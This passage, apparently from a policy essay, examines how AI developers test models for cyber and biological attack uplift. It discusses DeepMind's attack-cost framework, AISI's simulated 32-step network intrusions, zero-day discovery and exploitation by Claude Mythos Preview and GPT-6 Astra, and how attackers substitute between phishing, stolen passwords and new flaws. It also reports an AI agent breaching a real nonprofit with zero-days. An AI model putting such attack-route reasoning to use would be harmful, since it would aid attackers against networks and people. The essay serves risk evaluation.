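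Results on the individual tasks are more informative, because far more people completed one task than the whole sequence. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of them. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a slight disadvantage.

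The trial's results apply to a beginner who has to do the practical work himself, not to somebody with a few years' training or a group that recruits a technician. It used models from mid-2025, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable trial of 2026 models. Mythos 5 scored well above the mid-2025 models on the virology test, but the trial gives reason to doubt that laboratory success rises as fast as test scores. The trial can't show whether current models are safe in a beginner's hands.

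Anthropic's planning trial found an uplift of 2.53 times around the same time. The two trials used different models and participants, so 2.53 and 1.4 can't be compared precisely. But the gap is what we would expect if AI helps people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

AI may be more useful to would-be chemical attackers for the reason Danzig gave. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 rated its uplift higher than the typical rating for biology, and one of its strengths was following standard procedures. They also found arithmetic errors and said trained chemists would have to carry out the larger-scale work. Even so, a developer who measured only biological skills might underestimate the help available to a group like Aum.

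### Whether existing agents can do as much harm

Someone could still argue that developers should worry mainly about novel agents, because a terrorist with an existing agent might cause a local tragedy, but only a new one could cause a global catastrophe. The Rajneeshee outbreak killed nobody and the Tokyo attack killed thirteen people, far less than the catastrophic harm that both of Anthropic's thresholds address.

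Anthropic cites natural pandemics as evidence of how bad a biological catastrophe could be. It gives estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, that the 1918 flu killed 2% of the world's population and that the Black Death killed 30% of Europe's. The 1918 flu and the Black Death arose naturally, so harm on that scale doesn't require a human designer.

But the natural pandemics are weaker evidence about the agents that exist now. Covid-19 was new in that almost nobody had immunity to it when it appeared, whereas for many older diseases people have some immunity and doctors have vaccines or treatments. Natural pandemics also show what a pathogen can do once it is spreading freely, and an attacker has to get that far first, which Aum never did.

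Designing a new biological agent isn't a reliable way to cause a catastrophe, because the agent may not work and its designers can't know without testing it. Anthropic says it can't check whether the biological designs its models produce would work, which also makes the danger of novel agents hard to estimate.

A less likely attack can matter as much as a more likely one if it would kill more people. Suppose an attempt with an existing agent has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, and an attempt with a novel agent has a one in a million chance of killing 100 million (all four figures are invented). The expected number of deaths is 100 in each case. An AI system that made the attempt with the existing agent ten times as likely to succeed would add 900 expected deaths, but testing whether the system can help design novel agents would not detect that increase.

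Scale is also why Anthropic prioritizes biological agents with pandemic potential over chemical ones. It thinks an attacker would need many separate chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to stop them. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the very worst outcomes, but it means chemical weapons get less attention, even though Aum killed people with them and failed with biological ones.

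### Whether practical skill blocks both routes

Perhaps the best defence of a developer's tests is that every biological route requires practical skill, since somebody has to do the laboratory work whether the agent is existing or new. If beginners almost always fail at that work, even with AI, their failure supports an inability argument for both routes, whichever kind of agent the test covers.

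Anthropic says experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the ability to turn theory into practice. Hong and colleagues' trial supports those who think it matters a lot, at least for beginners using 2025 AI models. But a lack of skill doesn't hinder every group equally. The Rajneeshees had enough skill for their purpose, and a group that lacks it can recruit people who have it, as Aum tried to do.

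Nor does practical skill block the two routes equally. A new design usually has to go through several rounds of making and testing, whereas people have already established what an existing agent does. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of completing a round of laboratory work. The existing route needs one successful round and the novel route needs four in a row (again, invented figures):

| | Existing agent | Novel agent |
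|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% |
| With AI that raises each round to 70% | 70% | 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% |
| Uplift | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |

The existing route remains more likely throughout, but practical help makes a bigger proportional difference to the novel route because the benefit builds up over the rounds. This assumes the team can already design the agent. If neither the team nor the AI system can, better laboratory skills won't make the novel route possible.

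The relevant threshold therefore depends on the attacker. According to Anthropic, the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment finds that several states probably have active offensive chemical or biological programmes. Such a state presumably doesn't need help with existing agents, so a model's failure to reach CB-2 is useful evidence of how much the model would add to the state's programme, provided the developer also measures how much it speeds up experts. The same result is of little use in judging how much the model would help a lone graduate, who was never likely to design a new agent.

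Groups like Aum fall between the two, with some money and some trained people who lack experience in the right field. Beginners' results may underestimate how much AI would help such groups, and the virology test doesn't measure whether they could act on the answers. A repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial with current models could include scientists working outside their specialities, on equally harmless tasks, and record how often the model helps them recover after something goes wrong.

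## Testing whole attack chains instead of single skills

An attacker whose AI system fails at one step of an attack may know another route that doesn't need that step. Some evaluators therefore test many stages of an attack instead of one expert skill. Google DeepMind published a method for this in 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have estimated how much harm AI could add through several kinds of attack.

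### How DeepMind's framework works

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, aims to measure how much an AI system reduces the resources needed for each stage of an attack. The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and data on past breaches. They picked seven kinds of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting messages between two parties), zero-day attacks, and SQL injection and cross-site scripting (both attacks on websites).

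They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that took an attacker the most time and money. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included WannaCry, the Equifax breach and Stuxnet. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
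|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malware or an exploit) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery (getting the malware to the target) | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Evaluators then test the model on tasks that resemble the bottlenecks. They record how long the model takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on many targets. They combine these results into a score for how much the model reduces the resources an attacker needs. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

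### Why costs handle substitution better than a pass mark

A pass mark on one skill gives a yes or no about one route. With costs, an evaluator can add up the stages of each route and compare the totals, as Schneier did with his attack trees. In this invented example, the figures are days of work:

| | Exploit route, no AI | Exploit route, with AI | Phishing route, no AI | Phishing route, with AI |
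|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the target | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Get in | 100 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Operate inside | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 112 | 30 | 13 |

The AI system does not help an attacker find and exploit a new flaw, so a test of that skill would show no change. But with the system, the shortest attack takes 13 days instead of 30. Suppose a later model cuts the time to get in with an exploit from 100 days to 40. The test would show a large improvement, but the exploit route would still take 52 days, so an attacker who could use phishing would gain nothing. If the target's defences ruled out phishing, the same improvement would more than halve the attacker's work.

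Time estimates for an attack need to include failed attempts. If phishing works one time in ten and the attacker has to start again after each failure, a chain that takes 13 days per attempt will take 130 days, on average, to succeed.

A basket of attacks also shares a weakness with the fixed baskets of goods used to measure inflation. When some goods get cheaper, people buy more of them, so the cost of living falls by more than the price of the basket. Economists call this substitution bias. In the example, the average cost of the two routes falls by 17%, while the cost of the cheapest route falls by 57%. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their basket, but an update based on recorded attacks would come only after attackers had switched. Evaluators should therefore report the cheapest route to each harm as well as any average.

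To test whole attack chains, evaluators need to group attacks by the harm they cause, but DeepMind's list mostly groups them by technique. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI started from the same list when building their own models and pointed out that phishing is only one step of an attack. An evaluator can't say whether phishing is cheaper than a zero-day attack without deciding what both are meant to achieve, such as locking a hospital's files.

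The survey has a related limitation. It asked experts what it would cost to repeat each attack more or less as it happened, not whether a cheaper attack could have done the same damage. It also assumed that a Google security expert would do the work. An expert might write an exploit in a week that a beginner could never write, so the bottlenecks for a low-skilled attacker may be quite different.

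### What the 50 challenges tested

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now several generations old. They gave it 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the company Pattern Labs and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both of the trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard.

| Skill | Success rate | Number of challenges that would give this rate |
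|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

DeepMind published only the percentages, but the counts in the last column reproduce them exactly and add up to 11 of 50. If the counts are right, one more success would have doubled the rate for exploitation. The groups may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers suggest the model did better at operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, which it often got wrong.

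Even so, testing several stages is useful. A developer who tested only exploitation would have seen a success rate of 6.25% and missed that the model was much better at helping an intruder stay hidden. DeepMind concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and attack more targets.

DeepMind used the success rates to map where AI might reduce the effort an attack takes, but we can't tell from a 40% success rate on a set of challenges how many days of work the model would save. To find that out, evaluators would have to time people on the same tasks with and without the model.

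The bigger gap is that nothing in the published list of techniques involves deceiving a person, even though phishing is one of the seven kinds of attack. The challenges tested exploitation, evasion and attacks on simulated networks. The list for the delivery stage, where a phisher would send the message, contains technical methods such as cross-site scripting and intercepting traffic.

The appendix lists three bottlenecks for phishing: gathering information about the target, creating a malicious file or link, and sending it. It doesn't list persuading the victim to open the file or link, although it mentions that AI could write more convincing emails. The reconnaissance challenges cover some of the information gathering, since they include searching public sources. But a model could become far more persuasive without its score on the 50 challenges changing.

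### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the institute was moving away from capture-the-flag tasks. These typically involve a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with few false leads and nobody watching for intruders. Real intrusions involve a lot of tedious searching, which would bore hacking competitors. Ghanem thinks this work is still very valuable to test, because it probably includes the bottlenecks where he most wants to compare models with people.

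In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the model attacks an imitation company network of about 20 machines in four sections and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

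AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven attempts that failed must therefore have averaged about 18.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance. By the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the range on average.

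A small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would complete each step 96.3% of the time. To finish 60%, it would need to complete each step 98.4% of the time, a difference that a test of individual steps might barely detect.

The range can also give a rough idea of cost. DeepMind's survey used a salary of $500,000 a year, so 20 hours of an expert's time would cost about $5,000, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the cost of one long attempt by Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Opus 4.6 didn't finish the range in the April tests, but a model that cost the same per attempt and finished half its attempts would cost about $170 per completed attack.

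The July tests included models that anyone can download and run privately. The strongest of these, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. Each GLM-5.2 attempt cost an estimated $46. A developer that relies on safeguards, rather than on its model being unable to carry out an attack, therefore can't assume that attackers will have to use a model it controls.

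### Whether the model can choose its route

AISI describes its ranges as networks whose machines and vulnerabilities form "sequential attack chains". The model can try different actions at each step, but the designers chose which weaknesses exist and how one leads to another. Each range therefore tests the model on one long route, with some freedom in how it follows that route.

This makes it easy to compare models, because they all face the same steps. But if a model gets stuck, the test can't measure how well it would have done on later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a site with industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network, so AISI couldn't tell how well it could attack the industrial part. A month later, the newer version of the model finished the range in three of ten attempts.

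A real attacker who gets stuck may find another route. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting past a difficult step. If it could also try a second, independent route with the same odds, its chance of getting past would be 51%. Evaluators could build such alternatives into a range. They could also start some attempts after the hardest step, to find out whether a model that fails that step would still be useful to an attacker who can do it himself.

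AISI's ranges also start after the attacker has got into the network. Ghanem said in early 2025 that his team was doing less research on phishing because it thought the risk was already well evidenced and its time was better spent elsewhere. The ranges test the work attackers still have to do after getting in easily, so a poor result there supports an inability argument better than a poor result on finding flaws.

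Good evidence that phishing works doesn't show how much a new model adds to it. A test's starting point also matters. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model begins the range "The Last Ones" without any credentials. An attacker who had already tricked an administrator out of a password might be able to skip many of the steps, so a model that fails the range could still be good enough for that attacker.

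### Networks without defenders or employees

Nobody defends AISI's ranges, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chance of finishing undetected would be 0.95³², or about 19%, so a model that finished 60% of its attempts on the undefended network would finish only about 12%. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that it was impossible to tell from the result whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

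The range's lack of defenders matters more now that the best models can complete it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, argue that tests will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI would have to say whose defences it was simulating, because a model that a bank's security team would catch might go unnoticed at a small clinic.

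Some newer tests include defences and simulated employees. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI testing company Irregular, describes a set of private tests based on attack trees from real incidents. Irregular distinguishes three levels: a single task, a path along one branch of the tree, and a campaign with several possible paths. AISI's ranges are closest to a path. In a campaign, the model has to choose between paths and recover from a bad choice, which is much closer to technique substitution.

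The simulated employees vary in how suspicious they are and respond to attempts at manipulation. In some scenarios, the model also has to find login details in a recording of a meeting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on these tests, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That average doesn't show whether Astra got better at deceiving employees or at something else, so a developer worried about phishing would need separate results for each attack route.

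The realism of simulated employees also depends on their designers' assumptions. If the simulated employees are too trusting, clumsy messages that would fail in an office will work in the test, and if they are too suspicious, a dangerous model will look harmless. Evaluators could check the simulation by sending some of the same messages to real employees in the phishing exercises that companies already run, then adjust the simulated employees to match the real responses.

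Irregular has another set of tests, FrontierCyber, that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set path. Some challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which is a problem for any safety case that assumes routes that are harder for people are also harder for models.

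### Estimating harm across several routes

Even a good set of tests doesn't show how much damage attackers would do with the model. Murray and colleagues try to estimate this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a powerful state. The example below multiplies the same four factors as their model, with invented figures and an AI system that helps only the amateurs:

| | Amateur phishing, no AI | Amateur phishing, with AI | Skilled ransomware, with or without AI |
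|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50 |
| Attempts each per year | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $55,000 | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $5 million | $13.9 million | $20 million |

The total rises 35%, from $25 million to $33.9 million. A developer who had tested only the skills that ransomware gangs need would have expected no increase. None of the four numbers for phishing rises by more than half, but the combined increases multiply the damage from phishing by almost 2.8.

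Murray and colleagues estimated that phishing by amateurs was also where AI from late 2025 increased expected damage most, relative to the damage without AI. The estimate was based on AI already being able to write personalised emails and research their recipients. Critics of flaw-finding tests would predict this result, but it came from experts simulated by AI, not from people or experiments.

Human experts and simulated ones both gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half the true figure, the expected damage comes out at an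 eighth of what it should be. In some cases, the human experts expected AI to increase the damage by over ten times as much as the simulated experts did.

If the simulated experts were similarly cautious about phishing, the true increase could be larger than the model's estimate. But the human experts may be wrong instead, since nobody has data linking security test scores to the number of attacks that follow. Some simulated results are also hard to believe. For example, the model estimated that AI would reduce the damage from state espionage, partly because the simulated experts predicted that it would hinder the spies and partly because they gave ranges that were too narrow.

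The model doesn't cover attackers who switch routes. Murray and colleagues considered attack trees but decided they would need too many expert estimates and more data on particular networks than anybody has. Each scenario therefore follows one main path, with alternatives only within some of its stages. An attacker who tries phishing, fails and buys a stolen password instead doesn't fit neatly into either scenario.

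Murray and colleagues also left out attacks they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That is sensible for estimating today's damage, but it excludes a case very like the main example in Goemans and colleagues' safety-case template, an attack on infrastructure by a data analyst who knows little about hacking. Murray and colleagues recognise that if nobody attempts a certain kind of attack without AI, the expected damage starts at zero, and no percentage increase can describe what happens when AI makes the attack possible. Evaluators would have to estimate how many people would try it, with no past attempts to go on.

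## Where expert skill decides the outcome

A developer who tests an AI system only for expert skills can defend that choice much as Murray and colleagues defended leaving out amateur attacks on infrastructure. If the worst attacks require an expert, a system that can't do an expert's work won't cause them, even if it helps phishers a great deal.

### Why a developer might test expert skills first

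AI may add little to the easy routes, since they are already open to everyone, but it could give an ordinary criminal a new flaw that he would never have found himself. Suppose an AI system raises the chance of success from 2.5% to 8% by the password route, and from 0.001% to 1% by the exploit route (all four figures are invented). The chance of success rises about threefold by the password route and a thousandfold by the exploit route, which seems to favour testing the exploit route.

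The password route has gained 5.5 percentage points and the exploit route about one. With equal numbers of attempts, the exploit route matters more only if each success does over 5.5 times as much damage. AI can also help attackers choose whom to deceive. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked language models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. This research lets them aim phishing at people with administrator privileges instead of sending the same message to everyone.

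The developer's argument is stronger for hardened targets, like those the FortiGate attacker gave up on. Someone who must get into a particular company that has closed the easy routes may need to find a new flaw, so a model's failure to find one is good evidence that it can't help him.

Hardening is rarely complete, though, and an expert technique may reopen an easy route rather than replace it. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had an exploit for a popular open-source administration tool that let them skip the second login factor. The exploit worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. In Schneier's terms, the new flaw and the stolen login were two branches under an AND node. If criminals hold working passwords for 20 of a company's employees, the second factor makes all 20 useless until a flaw like this one lets the criminals bypass it. A flaw-finding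 test would have the advantage of measuring the scarcer of the two requirements.

A developer can also point out that defenders know how to stop ordinary attacks, though they don't always act on that knowledge, as Verizon's figures on unfixed flaws and Colonial Pipeline's old login showed. Defenders can also limit the damage when an attacker uses a new flaw. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports an attack on 21 September on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers look for flaws and warn the owners of affected systems. An AI agent used two zero-days in the institute's help-desk software to take complete control of a server within seconds. The institute had divided its network into separate parts, and its staff, who called the attack "loud and very very messy", stopped the agent from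 going deeper, although it had already copied some data.

The best reason to test for new flaws is that one flaw can expose many systems at once. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has an independent 1% chance of falling to a password attack this year. On average ten will fall, and the chance that 30 or more do is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same software, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that lets him in. The average is still ten, but he has a 1% chance of being able to get into every hospital. A developer whose main concern is catastrophe should therefore worry much more about the shared flaw.

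However, an attacker can reach many victims without a new flaw. WannaCry spread worldwide through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. An attacker can also go through a company that all the victims depend on, such as Change Healthcare. To justify testing only for new flaws, the developer would have to show that shared systems are protected well enough to rule out these other routes.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

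Until 2026, developers could usually report that their models were much worse than the best human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and released it first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic says the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

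Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how they gave copies of the model a program and its source code, asked each copy to concentrate on a different file, and had a final copy check the reports. People gave the initial instruction but usually took no part in the search.

| Software | What the model did | Effort |
|---|---|---|
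| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine, and several dozen other problems | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Found a 16-year-old flaw that would be hard to exploit, and several others | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | Found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a server | Several hours |
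| Linux, an operating system | Combined flaws to turn an ordinary user into an administrator, in nearly a dozen cases | Several thousand scans |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the fairer figure. In Linux, the model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them. It also found a flaw in a program that separates customers' virtual machines from the computer they run on, but did not build a working exploit.

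A model can be useful for this kind of search even if its test score is low. In another exercise, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it caused. The model took full control of the program in ten cases, a success rate of about 0.14%. An attacker who can make 7,000 cheap attempts needs only one flaw, though a model with the same score on a capture-the-flag test would look harmless. Evaluators should therefore report the cost of each success as well as the percentage.

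Claude Opus 4.6's results show that finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. The model had found flaws in the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a later model, produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A test of discovery alone would have made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was, at least when working by itself. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was its ability to build complete attack chains out of the flaws it found.

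People without expert skill could use the model too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. They resemble the data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' template, but they worked at an AI company and could presumably ask coworkers for help. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many engineers tried and failed.

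### How much outsiders could confirm

Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them to software makers. In the 198 reports they had reviewed by April, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if this rate holds for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic was paying the contractors, and it sent them the most severe findings, which may not be typical of the others.

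Software makers are more independent judges. OpenBSD's developers fixed the 27-year-old flaw, and FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the flaws in version 8.1. A separate security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, which showed that the flaw was exploitable. But at the time of the announcement, makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe the rest. It published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports and promised to publish the reports later. Readers will then be able to use the fingerprints to check that Anthropic didn't change the reports, but not that the reports are correct.

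The AI Security Institute tested the model independently that month, and the model became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack. This result supports Anthropic's general claim about the model's hacking ability but doesn't confirm the number of zero-days.

Mythos Preview was also good at exploiting flaws that other people had found. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues call known flaws in some ways "the more dangerous case", because attackers can use the fix to find the mistake and many machines don't have the fix yet. So even when a model can find new flaws with an expert's skill, it may do more harm through the easier task of exploiting known ones.

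### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines High and Critical levels for cyber capability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including in either of two ways. Critical also has two alternative conditions. At both levels, one clause is about software flaws and the other is about whole operations:

| Level | Clause about flaws | Clause about whole operations |
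|---|---|---|
| High | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Automates end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention | Devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

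Ordinary techniques could meet the High clauses. An "operationally relevant" flaw needn't be new, and an end-to-end operation could begin with a stolen password. At Critical, the flaw clause requires zero-days and the operations clause requires a novel strategy. A model that ran a campaign like GTG-1002's with common tools and no human decisions might well be High, but it wouldn't be Critical unless the strategy counted as novel, even if the campaign did more damage than a zero-day would have.

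OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra and limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

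The published evidence is about exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while using far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

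The zero-days matter more than the known flaws, because perfect scores on known flaws wouldn't have been enough for Critical. In assessments led by security experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

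These results fit the flaw clause. OpenAI's announcement reports no test of the operations clause, so it gives no direct evidence that Astra could plan and carry out a novel attack from start to finish. OpenAI didn't need that evidence, since either clause is enough, but it did have to interpret the flaw clause a little loosely. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and "without human intervention", whereas the announcement describes a browser and an operating system and says that Astra works without a person "guiding each step". Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, used nearly the same words with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A person could approve occasional decisions without guiding each step, and that would still be human intervention.

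Placing Astra at Critical was still reasonable. A developer that waits to see a model break many critical systems has waited too long, and a model that can break a hardened browser can probably break software that has had less scrutiny.

The definition also affects what OpenAI protects against. OpenAI says its safeguards must stop attackers from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. These requirements don't cover a criminal who wants help persuading a help desk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no separate figure for deception or stolen passwords, but it says it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

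### How other developers treat less skilled attackers

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, compared its members' thresholds as of January 2026. It found that members were commonly concerned about AI that helps non-experts conduct sophisticated attacks and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. Most members focus on less skilled attackers and generally say little about well-resourced experts.

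The developers' thresholds are mostly about whether an amateur could do what an expert does, rather than whether he could do more damage with an amateur's methods. Thresholds from five of the six developers mention zero-days or the discovery of new flaws. The Forum describes zero-day discovery as a "critical escalation point".

Anthropic's cyber threshold covers a model that can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", such as zero-day exploits, complex malware and large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic doesn't mention the attacker's skill in this threshold, though it does in its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind doesn't mention skill either. Its threshold depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale" through high-impact attacks, whatever technique the attacker uses.

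The table shows whether help with passwords, deception or known flaws would be enough to cross each threshold, without any help in finding new flaws:

| Developer and level | Would help with lower-skill techniques be enough? |
|---|---|
| Amazon | No, the model must help someone discover new flaws |
| Anthropic | Only if the resulting attacks count as sophisticated and destructive |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, if the added harm is severe |
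| Meta, Cyber 1 | Perhaps by deception, if the whole attack is automated; the target must have all its fixes installed and a second login factor |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | No, it requires zero-days |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Yes, for fraud and scams that cause widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft, Medium | Yes, for low-level phishing and similar deception |
| Microsoft, High | Possibly, because zero-days are only one example of how the model might help with destructive attacks |
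| Microsoft, Critical | Possibly, because a low-skilled attacker could exploit "major vulnerabilities" that are already public |
| OpenAI, High | Possibly, if the help removes a bottleneck to scaling attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Only through a novel strategy against hardened targets |

So some thresholds cover easier routes, although Microsoft's clearest example is at its Medium level. Several others depend on how a developer interprets words such as "sophisticated" and "bottleneck". The Forum acknowledges a similar problem with "significant" uplift, which nobody has defined precisely. It also leaves open how to count help that makes many novices slightly more dangerous, as opposed to help that lets one attacker do enormous damage.

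A broad threshold is of little use if the tests are narrow. The Forum suggests testing five abilities as signs that a model has crossed a threshold: planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining more control inside a network, and attacking a hardened target independently. Planning and gaining control would help an attacker who logged in with a stolen password. Deceiving people isn't one of the five, although the Forum lists it elsewhere among the skills evaluators currently test. Even if DeepMind's threshold were the broadest of all, its evaluators could miss a model that helps with phishing if they chose tasks from this list.

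### If finding new flaws becomes cheap

Technique substitution can also run the other way, with attackers turning from stolen passwords to new flaws if AI makes those cheap enough.

An attacker pays to find a flaw and build an exploit only once, but he needs a separate password for each victim. Suppose the exploit costs F to develop and each victim then costs him *e*, compared with *p* by the password route. Developing the exploit becomes cheaper when the number of victims exceeds

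F ÷ (p − e).

In an invented example, an exploit costs an attacker $200,000 plus $20 per victim, while the password route costs $400 per victim. The exploit would be cheaper overall only with at least 527 victims. If AI cuts the $200,000 to $20,000, the attacker needs only 53. But if it also halves the cost of the password route to $200 per victim, the attacker needs 112. Whether attackers switch therefore depends on how much AI helps with both routes, so a flaw-finding test can't settle the question.

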